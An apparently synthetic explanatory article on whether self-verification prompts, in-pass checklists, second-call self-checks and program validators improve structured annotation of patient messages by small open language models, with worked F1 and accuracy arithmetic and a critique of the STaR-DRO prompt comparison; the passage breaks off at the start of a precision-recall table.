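# Verification prompts and self-validation in structured prediction with small open language models

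## The task, and the ways a model can be asked to check itself

In work with language models, structured prediction means asking a model for records a program can read, rather than for free text. Each record has the same fields, and a written specification called the schema lists them and the values each may take. Some fields hold labels, which must come from a fixed list, and others hold evidence, usually words copied from the source. Hospitals use the method to turn reports and messages into data they can count, and companies use it to sort customer reviews.

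Models make mistakes in structured prediction, and the easiest remedy to try is adding a few lines to the prompt that tell the model to verify its answer. It is unclear whether these lines have any effect, particularly in small open models, meaning models with downloadable weights and up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). One reason for doubt is that the model has to detect a wrong label using the same weights that produced it.

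### One message and its record

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from Yale on prompting and training models to annotate messages that patients send to doctors through a hospital's secure portal. In the sample input for one prompt, a patient writes, "I need my prescription sent to the pharmacy". The drug is flecainide acetate, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The pharmacist has already asked for the prescription without success, and the patient has no pills left.

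The annotation describes what the writer of a message is doing, such as giving information, asking for it, offering thanks, or taking part in a decision. Each record has three fields. The Code is a broad category of communication, the Sub-code is a narrower category within it, and the Span is the passage of the message that supports both. The codebook has nine Codes and 38 Sub-codes, and each Code can be paired with only some of the Sub-codes.

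*STaR-DRO* gives no reference answer for this message. The nearest labelled case is in the paper that introduced the benchmark: Fodeh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EPPCMinerBen*, report that annotators put "Can you please update my Medication list" under Seeking Approval, a Sub-code of shared decision-making on the patient's side. By that precedent, the record for the prescription request would be:

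```
{"Code": "SharedDecisionPatient",
 "Sub-code": "Seeking Approval",
 "Span": "I need my prescription sent to the pharmacy"}
```

A complete answer would probably hold more than one record, since the patient also tells the doctor that the pills have run out.

### Five ways to get it wrong

| Error | What the model might write | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | The record above, broken off before the closing quotation mark and bracket | Yes |
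| Label not on the list | Code: `PrescriptionRequest` | Yes |
| Sub-label under the wrong parent | Code: `InfoGive`, Sub-code: `Seeking Approval` | Yes |
| Quotation not in the text | Span: "I need my prescription sent to my pharmacy" | Yes |
| Valid, well quoted, wrong | Code: `InfoGive`, Sub-code: `Generalinformation`, with the correct Span | No |

Ordinary code catches the first four. It tries to parse the output, checks that the Code is one of the nine, checks the pair against a table of permitted pairs, and searches the message for the quotation. In the expanded version of the corpus used in *EPPC-CARE* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), the pair check rules out most combinations, since only 52 of the 306 possible pairings of nine Codes and 34 Sub-codes are valid. *Multi-domain Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Industry* (White and Shimorina, 2025) lists similar detectable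 failures for a system that extracts opinions from customer reviews and staff surveys, and adds wrong field names.

The search for the quotation requires an exact match, so a model can fail it by correcting the patient's grammar. The patient wrote that the pharmacist "has try requesting it", and a model that changes this to "has tried requesting it" fails the test, although a human reader would find the passage at once. A quotation can also pass the test and be useless as evidence. For example, the doctor's name appears in the message, but quoting it wouldn't support any label about a prescription.

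The fifth record passes every test because `InfoGive` permits `Generalinformation` and the quotation is exact, but it treats a request as a statement of fact. Rejecting it takes some understanding of the message. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) create errors of this kind for training. They take a correct set of records, replace one label with another that the model tends to confuse with it, leave the quotation unchanged, and use the result as an example of a worse answer.

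People disagree about such cases too. The two annotators behind the benchmark reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An adjudicator and consensus meetings settled the differences, so a label counted as wrong is sometimes one that could reasonably have been chosen as correct.

The line between the fourth and fifth kinds of error can also move. Each message in the corpus has a flag showing whether it went from patient to provider or the reverse. If a model labels a patient's message `SharedDecisionProvider`, the label is on the list but wrong. Code can catch this error too, provided the rule is written in code and not only in the prompt.

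### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose annotators assigned ten labels across a few messages, and a model predicts eight labels, six of them right. Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the model found, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Doubling the number of correct predictions and dividing by the total number of predictions and reference labels gives the same figure, 12/18. The Yale papers mostly add up the counts over all messages before dividing, so common labels weigh more than rare ones.

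Models with very different precision and recall can have the same F1. A model that predicts twenty labels, including all ten correct ones, has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 20/30, or 0.67 again. Fodeh and colleagues therefore report precision and recall separately in *EPPCMinerBen*.

F1 also doesn't show why a prediction failed. The first model's two wrong predictions might be listed labels in the wrong place or names the model made up, and F1 would be 0.67 either way. If the model made up both names, a few lines of code could delete them, which would raise precision to 6/6 and F1 to 12/16, or 0.75. The same code would delete nothing if the wrong predictions were listed labels in the wrong place.

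Scores for quotations hide even more. *STaR-DRO* counts a predicted Span as correct if either the predicted or the reference Span contains all the words of the other, or if the words they share make up at least 60% of the distinct words in both. The altered quotation in the table, with "my pharmacy" for "the pharmacy", shares seven of eight distinct words with the original, so it earns full credit even though it does not appear in the message. The rule is reasonable for forgiving small differences in where a passage begins and ends, but it means that a high Span F1 does not prove the quotations are real. White and Shimorina avoid the problem by counting invalid outputs and matches with the reference in separate tables.

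*STaR-DRO* scores Codes, Sub-codes and Spans separately, so one cannot tell from its three scores how many whole records are right. *EPPC-CARE* adds a stricter measure, Triplet F1, which counts a record as correct only when all three of its fields match the reference.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Most ways of asking a model to check itself borrow from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues described in 2022. The prompt asks for intermediate steps before the answer, or shows worked examples that contain them. This can affect the answer because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the model first writes that the patient is the speaker, that the sentence asks for an action, and that a request of this sort counts as seeking approval, those sentences become part of the input it uses to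 choose the Code. The output is longer, but no extra call is needed. The steps can be wrong, and wrong steps also influence the label. The model must also write the steps out for this to work. The baseline prompt in *STaR-DRO* asks for step-by-step reasoning and then, a few lines later, for a final result without any explanation, which leaves the model nowhere to write the steps.

### Four forms of checking

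A *verification prompt* adapts chain-of-thought to a particular task by giving the model the label definitions, the message and a list of named checking steps. *STaR-DRO* uses four steps: work out who is speaking and why; break the message into phrases and match each to a label; copy out the supporting words; and cross-check the result. If the cross-check turns up an invalid pair of labels, the model is told to return to the second step and choose again. All of this happens in one call. Depending on the output format, the model may write out the steps and then the record, or the record alone. Because a model cannot delete tokens it has already produced, it can revise its labels only in written reasoning that comes before the final record.

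An *in-pass gate* is a checklist at the end of the instructions that the model should apply before it answers, within the same generation. The one in *STaR-DRO* has six items:

1. The output parses.
2. Every Sub-code is valid for its Code.
3. Every quotation is exact.
4. Each label is the best match in meaning.
5. The model has applied the rules for easily confused labels.
6. The annotation would stand up to expert review.

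Code could test the first three, but the others need judgement. The gate adds a little text to the prompt but no extra model call. The model outputs only the record, which has no field for the results of the checks, so nobody can tell from the output whether any checking took place. In the printed prompt, the checklist also comes before the patient's message, when there is no answer to check. Fodeh and colleagues describe the gate as an audit that verifies the answer without asking the model to change it. In practice, it does not observably keep, drop or replace anything. If it helps, it does so by making a good first answer more likely.

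A *second-call self-check* produces a reply that can be inspected. After the model gives its record, a new request presents the message, the relevant definitions and the proposed record, and asks whether the record is right. The reply may be a bare yes or no, a critique, or a corrected record. Checking all of a message's records together adds one call. Checking them separately adds one call per record, so a message with three records needs four calls in all. Some methods repeat the process several times. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), for example, alternates critique and revision. *STaR-DRO* rejects such loops in favour of single-pass inference, citing efficiency, reproducibility and doubts that a model can reliably correct itself without outside feedback.

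A *program validator* is ordinary code that tests the output against the schema, the label list and the source text. The model receives no feedback and generates nothing more unless the developer sends back the error message and asks for another attempt, which requires another call. A validator usually accepts or rejects the output, but it can also make limited repairs. When a quotation is missing from the source, White and Shimorina replace it with the passage that needs the fewest character changes to match. In *EPPC-CARE*, code compares each Sub-code with those its Code permits and corrects the invalid ones. *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that future systems pair small models with rule-based validation. A related technique, constrained decoding, restricts the tokens the model may produce so that the output has to fit the schema.

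A check can be used to filter predictions or to revise them. A filter keeps or drops each prediction. It can never raise recall, because it cannot add records the model missed. If no record covers the empty pill bottle, for example, filtering will not create one. Revision replaces one prediction with another, which can recover a missed label but can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Why small open models

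Privacy is the usual reason to run a model on site. The messages in *EPPC-CARE* come from real patients, and Fodeh and colleagues kept the text within the institution by running every model on local machines. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, lists two further advantages: there is no fee per query, and the model stays frozen, so its behaviour does not change when a vendor updates or withdraws it. That stability can matter to a hospital that runs the same extraction for years.

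A model that runs locally has to be small only if the hardware is limited. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) gives the example of dental schools and practice-based research networks, where a large model may need too much memory and computing power. Hardware is also a constraint outside medicine. White and Shimorina work at the research arm of the telecoms company Orange, which processes hundreds of thousands of reviews and survey responses a year. Their project's stakeholders asked for models that run locally on minimal hardware, and they tested models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. At that volume, a second call for every text would add hundreds of thousands of calls a year, so a self-check has to improve the results enough to justify the extra computation.

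### What the evidence has to show

A comparison of two prompts can show the effect of checking only if the checking instruction is the only difference between them. This is a problem for *STaR-DRO*, whose six-part prompt includes the verification steps and the gate but also changes the layout, the label rules and the output format. Experiments that have the model reason before answering also have to separate improvements in the labels from changes in how often the output parses.

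Evaluating a separate self-check requires counting both the errors it catches and the correct records it rejects. Measurements of checking ability across model sizes and families are most useful when the models judge their own mistakes, since errors planted by a researcher may be easier to spot. Where a validator is available, the model's check helps only by catching errors the validator would miss, which are mostly of the fifth kind. For a fine-tuned model, one with further training on labelled examples of the task, the evaluation also needs to establish which errors remain after training, because a check on quotations is of little use if the model already copies them exactly.

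## When a check raises accuracy: the arithmetic

A check on a model's output can accept a wrong prediction or reject a correct one. The true-accept rate, t, is the share of correct predictions that the check accepts, and the false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. A good check has a high t and a low f. How good it must be to raise accuracy depends on what happens to the rejected predictions and on the model's accuracy before the check.

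### Deleting what the check rejects

Suppose a model makes TP correct predictions and FP wrong ones (true and false positives) on texts where annotators marked G records. Its F1 is 2·TP / (TP + FP + G). A filter keeps t·TP of the correct predictions and f·FP of the wrong ones, while G stays the same:

F1 after filtering = 2·t·TP / (t·TP + f·FP + G)

This is larger than the original F1 exactly when

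(t − f)·FP > (1 − t)·G

TP cancels out, so the condition depends only on the two rates and the number of wrong predictions per true record. For example, with 100 true records, a model might make 120 predictions and get half of them right.

| Check | Right records kept | Wrong records kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.545 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.5 | 54 | 30 | 0.643 | 0.54 | 0.587 |
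| t = 0.7, f = 0.4 | 42 | 24 | 0.636 | 0.42 | 0.506 |

Both checks raise precision by about the same amount, but the strict one also discards 18 correct records, and F1 is lower than with no check. The two sides of the inequality are 24 and 10 for the lenient check, and 18 and 30 for the strict one.

Filters help most when a model over-predicts. The strict check raises F1 only when wrong predictions outnumber true records. If the model had made 120 wrong predictions instead of 60, the strict check would have raised F1 from 0.429 to 0.442. The lenient check raises F1 when there is more than one wrong prediction for every four true records, so it would still hurt a model that makes few wrong predictions. With 60 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, it lowers F1 from 0.667 to 0.659.

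A check that accepts every record uses an extra model call and changes nothing. A check that rejects records at random (t equal to f, both below 1) always lowers F1. A check that never rejects a correct record cannot lower F1, so it is safe to have a program delete made-up labels. A filter cannot recover missed records, so with 40 missed, even a perfect filter would leave recall at 0.60 and F1 at 0.75.

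An older result on classifiers leads to the same condition. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that a classifier with calibrated probabilities gets its highest F1 by keeping every label whose probability is at least half that F1. Calibrated means that labels rated at 30% are right 30% of the time. Similarly, a filter raises F1 if the share of deleted predictions that are right is below half the starting F1. That threshold is 27% here, so the lenient check meets the condition, with 17% of its deleted predictions right, and the strict check fails it, with 33%.

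Keeping a record raises expected F1 when its chance of being right is above half of F1, a threshold that can never exceed 0.5. The self-check prompt "is this record correct?" encourages the model to reject any record that is more likely wrong than right, which is usually too strict for F1. In the example, a record with a 40% chance of being right is worth keeping. A hospital that acts on each record without review might still want that record rejected, because it gives precision more weight than F1 does.

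### Replacing what the model wrote

Revision has its own pair of rates: the share of wrong answers it fixes and the share of right answers it spoils. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, a 2024 paper on self-correction, already separated the two. If a fraction A of the answers is right at the start, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × fix rate − A × spoil rate

so accuracy rises only if the fix rate is more than A/(1 − A) times the spoil rate. At 80% accuracy the factor is four. Out of 100 answers, spoiling 5% of the 80 right ones loses four, and the model has to fix four of the 20 wrong ones to get back to where it started. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how quickly the factor grows, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

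Two results from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 17.4% of its answers right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 25.5 points. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3% and needed to correct about 46% of its wrong answers to offset the new errors.

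BoolQ is probably the closest of Zhang's three benchmarks to labelling messages, because its answers come from a fixed set and must be based on a passage. Revision also did worst on BoolQ, where always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal inference test. The BoolQ accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that started near the 80% in the example above, fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared on BoolQ lowered average accuracy across 11 models, but the size of the drop depended on the wording and was smallest with a neutral prompt.

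Large gains from a very low starting accuracy deserve some suspicion, because an answer that cannot be parsed counts as wrong, and a second call that only reformats it counts as a fix. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) ran the same models and tasks with prompts that tended to cut answers short and then with repaired prompts, and the apparent effect of revision changed from harm to gain. Broken output is common in structured prediction, so a study has to count these formatting repairs separately.

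Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich cites a published test in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It may have fixed none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

Repeating the revision doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the fix and spoil rates stay constant, accuracy over repeated rounds approaches the fix rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With the rates measured for Llama-3.1-70B, that limit is about 87%, still below the accuracy of the model's first attempt.

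The same rule applies to records if revision changes labels without adding or removing records. The denominator of F1 then stays fixed, and precision takes the place of A. In the filter example precision is 0.50, so the factor is one, and revision raises F1 if it fixes a larger share of the wrong predictions than it spoils of the right ones. A poor extractor therefore has more to gain from revision than a good one. Revision can correct at most 40 of the 60 wrong predictions, because the model missed only 40 true records. The other 20 can only be deleted.

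### When the checker is the model that made the error

Suppose a model misreads the request for flecainide as a statement of fact and labels it `InfoGive`. A second call to the same model with the same message will probably repeat the misreading, which makes `InfoGive` look right. The second call would be much more likely to catch the error if the model had interpreted the request correctly but written the wrong Sub-code. The generator's and checker's errors are correlated when the checker tends to go wrong on the same messages, and f rises with the share of the model's errors that are misreadings of this kind.

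A simple checker ignores the proposed answer, solves the task again and accepts if the two answers match. Its f is the chance that, when the first answer is wrong, the second repeats the mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a similar test with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When a model had been wrong and answered again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

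That could mean the questions were hard for all the models. To separate the two explanations, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written that answer itself. The task involves images, so these ratios may differ for text tasks.

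Correlation raises t as well, since a model that reads a message correctly once will probably do so again. With the same prompt and no randomness, the re-solving checker accepts everything. A self-check that only repeats the model's first reading is therefore more likely to be useless than harmful as a filter.

Repeated checks by the same model help less than independent checks would, because the errors that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers answers that are right half the time and a check that accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. One check raises precision to 76.9%. Five independent checks would raise it to 99.8%, but if verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, five checks raise it to only 95.3%. If the model accepts some errors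 every time, precision has a ceiling. In the filter example, if half of the 60 wrong records always pass, no number of checks can raise precision above 60/90, or 0.67. Han's figures come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from tests on language models.

Using a different model as the checker should reduce the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also make the same errors, more so when they share a developer or a base architecture, so a model from another family is a better choice of checker than one from the same family.

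Some errors may go uncorrected only because the model never starts looking for them. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" after a model's wrong output removed most of the gap between how well it corrected its own errors and how well it corrected the same kind of error from someone else. The benchmark exaggerates that gap because it includes a model's own errors only if the model had already left them uncorrected. Still, a one-word prompt could not have helped if the models had lacked the knowledge to correct themselves.

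### Trying again until an answer passes

A system need not delete a rejected answer. It can ask the model for another one and check that, until something passes. With unlimited attempts, each with the same chance A of being right, final accuracy becomes

t·A / (t·A + f·(1 − A))

which is higher than A whenever t is greater than f. This is much easier to satisfy than the condition for a filter. The strict check that lowered F1 in the table would now raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.636, because a new answer replaces each one it rejects. The price is about 1.8 attempts per answer on average, each with its own check.

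*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for answers that take several steps, where the model checks each step and retries the ones it rejects. The theorem guarantees an improvement exactly when the false-accept and false-reject rates add up to less than 1, that is, when t is greater than f. Small gains at each step also compound. If each step is right 80% of the time, t = 0.7 and f = 0.2, checking and retrying raises accuracy per step to 93% and the chance of getting five steps in a row right from 33% to 71%.

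The proof assumes an unlimited budget and a fresh, equally good chance on every retry. The second assumption fits text labelling poorly. A model that misreads a message will tend to misread it again, and with randomness turned off it will return the identical record. Yu and colleagues address this in an appendix, where the chance of producing and accepting a right step falls with each retry. Suppose steps start out 80% accurate, the check wrongly rejects 10% of right steps, and the chance of producing and accepting a right step falls by a tenth per retry. The guarantee then requires f to be below 44%, whereas the simple theorem allowed anything under 90%. If the check wrongly rejects 18% or more of the right steps, there is no guarantee, although retrying might still help.

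The theorem also assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong and that the steps lead to one answer. But annotators disagree about labels, and a message can contain several records, so retrying the records the model found does not recover the ones it missed.

The experiments are even further from patient messages. Yu and colleagues trained tiny networks, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. A program supplied the correct verdicts for training, using exact rules that determine whether a step is right. No such rule separates Seeking Approval from a general statement. Retrying helped all but the smallest networks. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the multiplication networks mostly rejected fewer right steps and accepted more wrong ones.

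In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested retrying with ordinary language models. They predicted the gain by subtracting a model's accuracy from the formula's result, and the prediction matched actual retries better with ten attempts than with three. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

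A system can also use a weak check to choose which answers to send to a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which the weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the strong check's verdict is treated as the truth. If the weak scores are calibrated, the best policy uses two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check. The number of strong checks avoided depends on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. A weak check could be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer the same score, equal to the overall proportion of correct answers, but it would not help in choosing which answers to send on.

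In practice nobody knows in advance that the scores are calibrated, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The algorithm is guaranteed to limit both the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected without a strong check, however good or bad the weak check is. To detect its errors, it must occasionally call the strong check at random, even when the weak check gives a confident score. On small Sudoku puzzles, always using the strong check solved 44.2% with 5.32 strong calls per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong calls per puzzle, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%.

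For patient messages, the strong check would have to be a trained annotator, since code cannot judge whether a valid label fits the message. Annotators are expensive, and their average kappa of 0.74 falls short of the perfect judgment that the theory assumes. A model's yes or no is also a coarse score. In the filter example, records that pass the lenient check are correct 64% of the time and those that fail it 17%, so a hospital that wanted few errors would still have to send most of the accepted records to the annotator.

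The guarantee is also loose for small datasets. With 1,000 wrong records, a one-in-ten chance of a random strong check and 95% confidence, the margin in the bound exceeds 30 percentage points. If the target is to accept 15% of wrong records, the bound on the actual rate is therefore above 45%. The error rates in the experiments settled near their 15% target, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

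### Where t and f come from

These formulas don't give the values of t and f. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured t = 0.98 and f = 0.68 for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Those values would raise F1 in the filter example from 0.545 to 0.589, but there is no reason to expect the same values on patient messages or from a smaller model.

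Measuring them requires running the model on a labelled sample, sorting its predictions into right and wrong, and counting how many of each the check accepts. The predictions have to be the model's own, because Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own. Sample size also matters, because with 60 wrong predictions and an f near 0.5, the 95% margin of error on f is about 13 points either way. Errors in t matter more than errors in f. In the filter example, one point of t has the same effect on the condition as 2.7 points of f, so a check that looks worthwhile can be harmful if it rejects slightly more correct records than it did in the sample.

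Neither t nor f can be measured for a verification prompt or an in-pass gate, because there is no finished first record for the check to accept or reject. The only option is to compare prompts with and without the instruction.

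## A controlled comparison on patient messages

Fodeh and colleagues compared two prompts in *STaR-DRO*. Eight open models from three families, none trained on the task, annotated the same patient messages once with a baseline prompt and once with a longer prompt that includes the four-step verification routine and the closing quality gate. Only the prompt changed between runs, but the two prompts had other differences besides these checks.

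### The test set and the Span score

The test set of the benchmark, EPPC Miner (EPPC stands for electronic patient-provider communication), holds 752 messages from Yale New Haven Health, 449 by patients and 303 by clinicians, averaging 37 words each. Splitting them into sentences gives 1,933 test items. For each item, the model receives the sentence, its neighbours on either side and the flag for the message's direction, and outputs a list of records.

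Some labels are far more common than others. Annotators used `InfoGive` 930 times and `PartnershipPatient` 839 times, and these two Codes make up more than 65% of the total. They used `InfoSeekSDOH`, which covers questions about social conditions such as housing and income, only 26 times. The most frequent Sub-codes are salutation (333) and signoff (296). Because the scores pool all the labels, a prompt that helps a model distinguish salutations from signoffs can raise Sub-code F1 more than one that helps it recognise shared decisions.

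The Span score counts a predicted quotation as a match if it contains the reference passage or is contained in it. If the reference is "I need my prescription sent to the pharmacy", both the single word "prescription" and the entire message get full credit. A model that quotes whole sentences can therefore reach a high Span recall without picking out the right phrase. Overlapping quotations can also inflate recall, because the formula counts every predicted quotation that matches something. If three overlapping quotations match one reference passage and a second passage goes unmatched, recall is 3/4, although the model found only one of the two passages.

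### What the new prompt adds

Fodeh and colleagues divide the new prompt into six modules. The baseline has weaker counterparts to several of them.

| Module | New prompt | Baseline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Layout | Tagged blocks, an expert role, accuracy targets | Numbered instructions, a role |
| 2. Label rules | Rules for labels that are easy to confuse | Label definitions only |
| 3. Verification routine | Four steps, the last with six checks | Five steps, with one check on the Sub-code |
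| 4. Direction | Rules linking the flag to certain Codes | No mention of the flag |
| 5. Output format | Valid JSON pattern, exact quotations, empty list allowed | Faulty JSON pattern, no empty list |
| 6. Quality gate | Six-item checklist | Reminder that the Sub-code must belong to the Code |

The tags in the first module mark where each block of instructions begins and ends. Fodeh and colleagues introduced them because models follow a rule less reliably when it appears far from where it applies. The module also describes the model as an expert with over 95% accuracy and sets a target of more than 98% for quotations.

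The label rules come from the annotators' disagreements. A greeting at the start of a message is a salutation, and a closing phrase is a signoff. Simple thanks at the end also count as a signoff, but thanks for something specific count as appreciation. Other rules separate patient Codes from provider Codes, concrete coordination with another provider from a promise of future updates, and a request for the patient's opinion from an invitation to take part.

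These rules probably fit the test set unusually well. *EPPCMinerBen* reports that the team annotated 100 messages together and then 13 batches of 50 independently, for a total of 750. The test set has 752 messages, so the disagreements behind the rules seem to have arisen over the test messages themselves. Giving a model the annotators' conventions is legitimate, but the rules may help less on messages from another hospital, where the confusion could involve other labels.

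Under the direction module, a message to a patient takes provider Codes and a message from a patient takes patient Codes. Only `Partnership` and `SharedDecision` have separate patient and provider versions, so the rule excludes two of the nine Codes for each message, although Fodeh and colleagues write that it halves the number of eligible Codes.

### The verification routine and the gate

The third module, the verification routine, includes checks well before its final step. In step 2, after matching each phrase to a Code, the model confirms that the Sub-code belongs under that Code. In step 3, it copies the shortest complete phrase that supports the label and compares it with the message character by character. If the phrase does not appear exactly, the model is told to reject the annotation.

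The prompt marks step 4, the cross-check, as the most important. Five of the six questions in that step also appear in the gate. The remaining question is whether the model has analysed every relevant phrase.

The loop sends the model back to step 2 when a pair is invalid or when any label is not the best match in meaning. If the model first labeled the request in the flecainide message `InfoGive`, it would find in step 4 that asking for a prescription fits Seeking Approval better and return to step 2 to change both labels.

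The prompt differs slightly from its description in the paper's appendix. Step 3 of the prompt tells the model to drop an annotation if its quotation is missing from the message, but the appendix says that this also sends the model back to choose again. The routine therefore combines filtering (dropping annotations) with revision (choosing again). The difference matters for recall because a correctly labelled request with one altered word in its quotation would be lost if the model followed the prompt, but could be kept if it followed the appendix.

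The gate replaces the question about covering every relevant phrase with a check that the output parses. The omitted question is the only one in either list that could lead the model to add a record. The gate ends with the line "Quality over speed", and every item on its list gives the model a reason to withhold or change a record.

The routine also contains mistakes. Step 2's list of possible intents for a phrase includes `CareCoordinationProvider` and `CareCoordinationPatient`, which are not among the nine Codes, and omits `InfoGive`, the most frequent Code in the data. The definitions later in the prompt give the correct names, but a model that followed step 2 literally would produce labels that no annotator used.

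### Scores before and after

The table gives F1 with the baseline prompt and then with the new one, without worked examples. The Llama scores are means of three runs.

| Model | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 27.60 → 24.65 | 5.21 → 5.80 | 10.31 → 8.51 |
| Llama 3B | 30.36 → 39.66 | 12.57 → 17.24 | 15.70 → 50.39 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 → 52.84 | 0.00 → 38.26 | 42.65 → 65.69 |
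| Llama 70B | 64.53 → 68.92 | 41.80 → 50.34 | 71.02 → 84.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.44 → 43.23 | not stated | 34.83 → 62.14 |

The new prompt helped every model in the table except the smallest. Llama 1B lost about three points on Codes and two on Spans, and its gain of 0.59 on Sub-codes is too small to mean much. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the losses to the denser prompt. The 3B model gained 34.69 points on Spans, the most of any model in the table, although they report Gemma 2B's 27.31 as the largest gain.

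A program that labelled every sentence `InfoGive` would get up to 930 of its 1,933 predictions right. With about 2,700 reference labels, its Code F1 would be near 40. Llama 3B with the new prompt scores no higher than that, and Llama 1B scores lower with either prompt. Models this small can improve their scores by giving fewer absurd answers, without understanding the messages much better.

The paper presents the comparison for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Gemma 2 9B in charts, and reports the same general pattern. In a separate test of label names, Qwen2.5-14B reached a Sub-code F1 of 49.2 and a Span F1 of about 78. That test appears to have used the new prompt, because Llama 8B scored 38.4 on Sub-codes in it, almost exactly its score in the table. The 14B model's Sub-code score is within about a point of Llama 70B's. These figures come without a baseline, so they can't be used to measure how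 much the prompt contributed.

An earlier result suggests that the baseline prompt was weak for the largest model. In *EPPCMinerBen*, the same Llama 70B model reached a Code F1 of 67.03 on the same sentences. The new prompt beats that score by 1.9 points, compared with 4.4 points over the baseline in *STaR-DRO*. The comparison is rough because *EPPCMinerBen* treats Codes, Sub-codes and evidence as separate tasks and also tests prompts with examples.

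### The 8B model and the average

The main result is an average gain of 15.90 points in Code F1 across the four Llama models. Most of the gain comes from the 8B model, which scored zero on Codes and Sub-codes with the baseline prompt.

| Average gain in F1 | Code | Sub-code | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama models, no examples | 15.90 | 13.02 | 17.40 |
| Without the 8B model | 3.58 | 4.60 | 15.52 |
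| Four Llama models, one example in each prompt | 4.64 | 5.27 | 16.99 |

With one worked example, the 8B model's Code F1 reached 51.08 under the baseline prompt, close to the 52.84 it reached with the new prompt and no example. The new prompt's average gain is about four or five points for labels and over 15 for Spans, whether the 8B model is excluded or every model is given an example. The gain in Spans therefore doesn't depend on the 8B model's collapse.

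The collapse looks like a problem with output format. A model that misapplied the Codes would still assign `InfoGive` correctly sometimes, but precision and recall were both 0.00. The model's quotations matched 87% of the reference passages, so the scoring program could read the output.

The baseline's output pattern may explain these results. Each placeholder in the pattern ends with an underscore and a number, as in `_1`. A model that copied this ending would write `InfoGive_1`, which matches no label. A quotation with the same ending could still count as a match, because the rest of its words would match the reference. The paper includes no model output, so this is a guess, but it would account for the zeros, the reasonable Span score and the recovery after a single example.

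Fodeh and colleagues credit the recovery to the tagged layout, the stricter format and the quality gate. The gate can't have been necessary, since one example achieved nearly the same result without it. In the test of label names, the 8B model's Sub-code F1 fell from 38.4 to 0 when the team replaced the descriptive labels with short codes in angle brackets. If that test used the new prompt, the gate wasn't sufficient either, because the model got no Sub-codes right despite a checklist telling it to verify them.

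The results with two examples don't isolate the effect of the new prompt, because the printed baseline rows repeat the scores from the test without examples. The reported rise for Llama 3B, from 30.36 to 50.12, therefore compares a prompt that has two examples with one that has none. If the baseline rows were correct, the 8B model would also have recovered with one example and collapsed again with two. The figures do show that examples help small models use the new prompt. Adding two examples to it raised Llama 1B's score from 24.65 to 35.36 on Codes and from 8.51 to 30.03 on Spans.

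### Fewer records, higher precision

Precision and recall moved in opposite directions for most of the models.

| Model | Code precision | Code recall | Span precision | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
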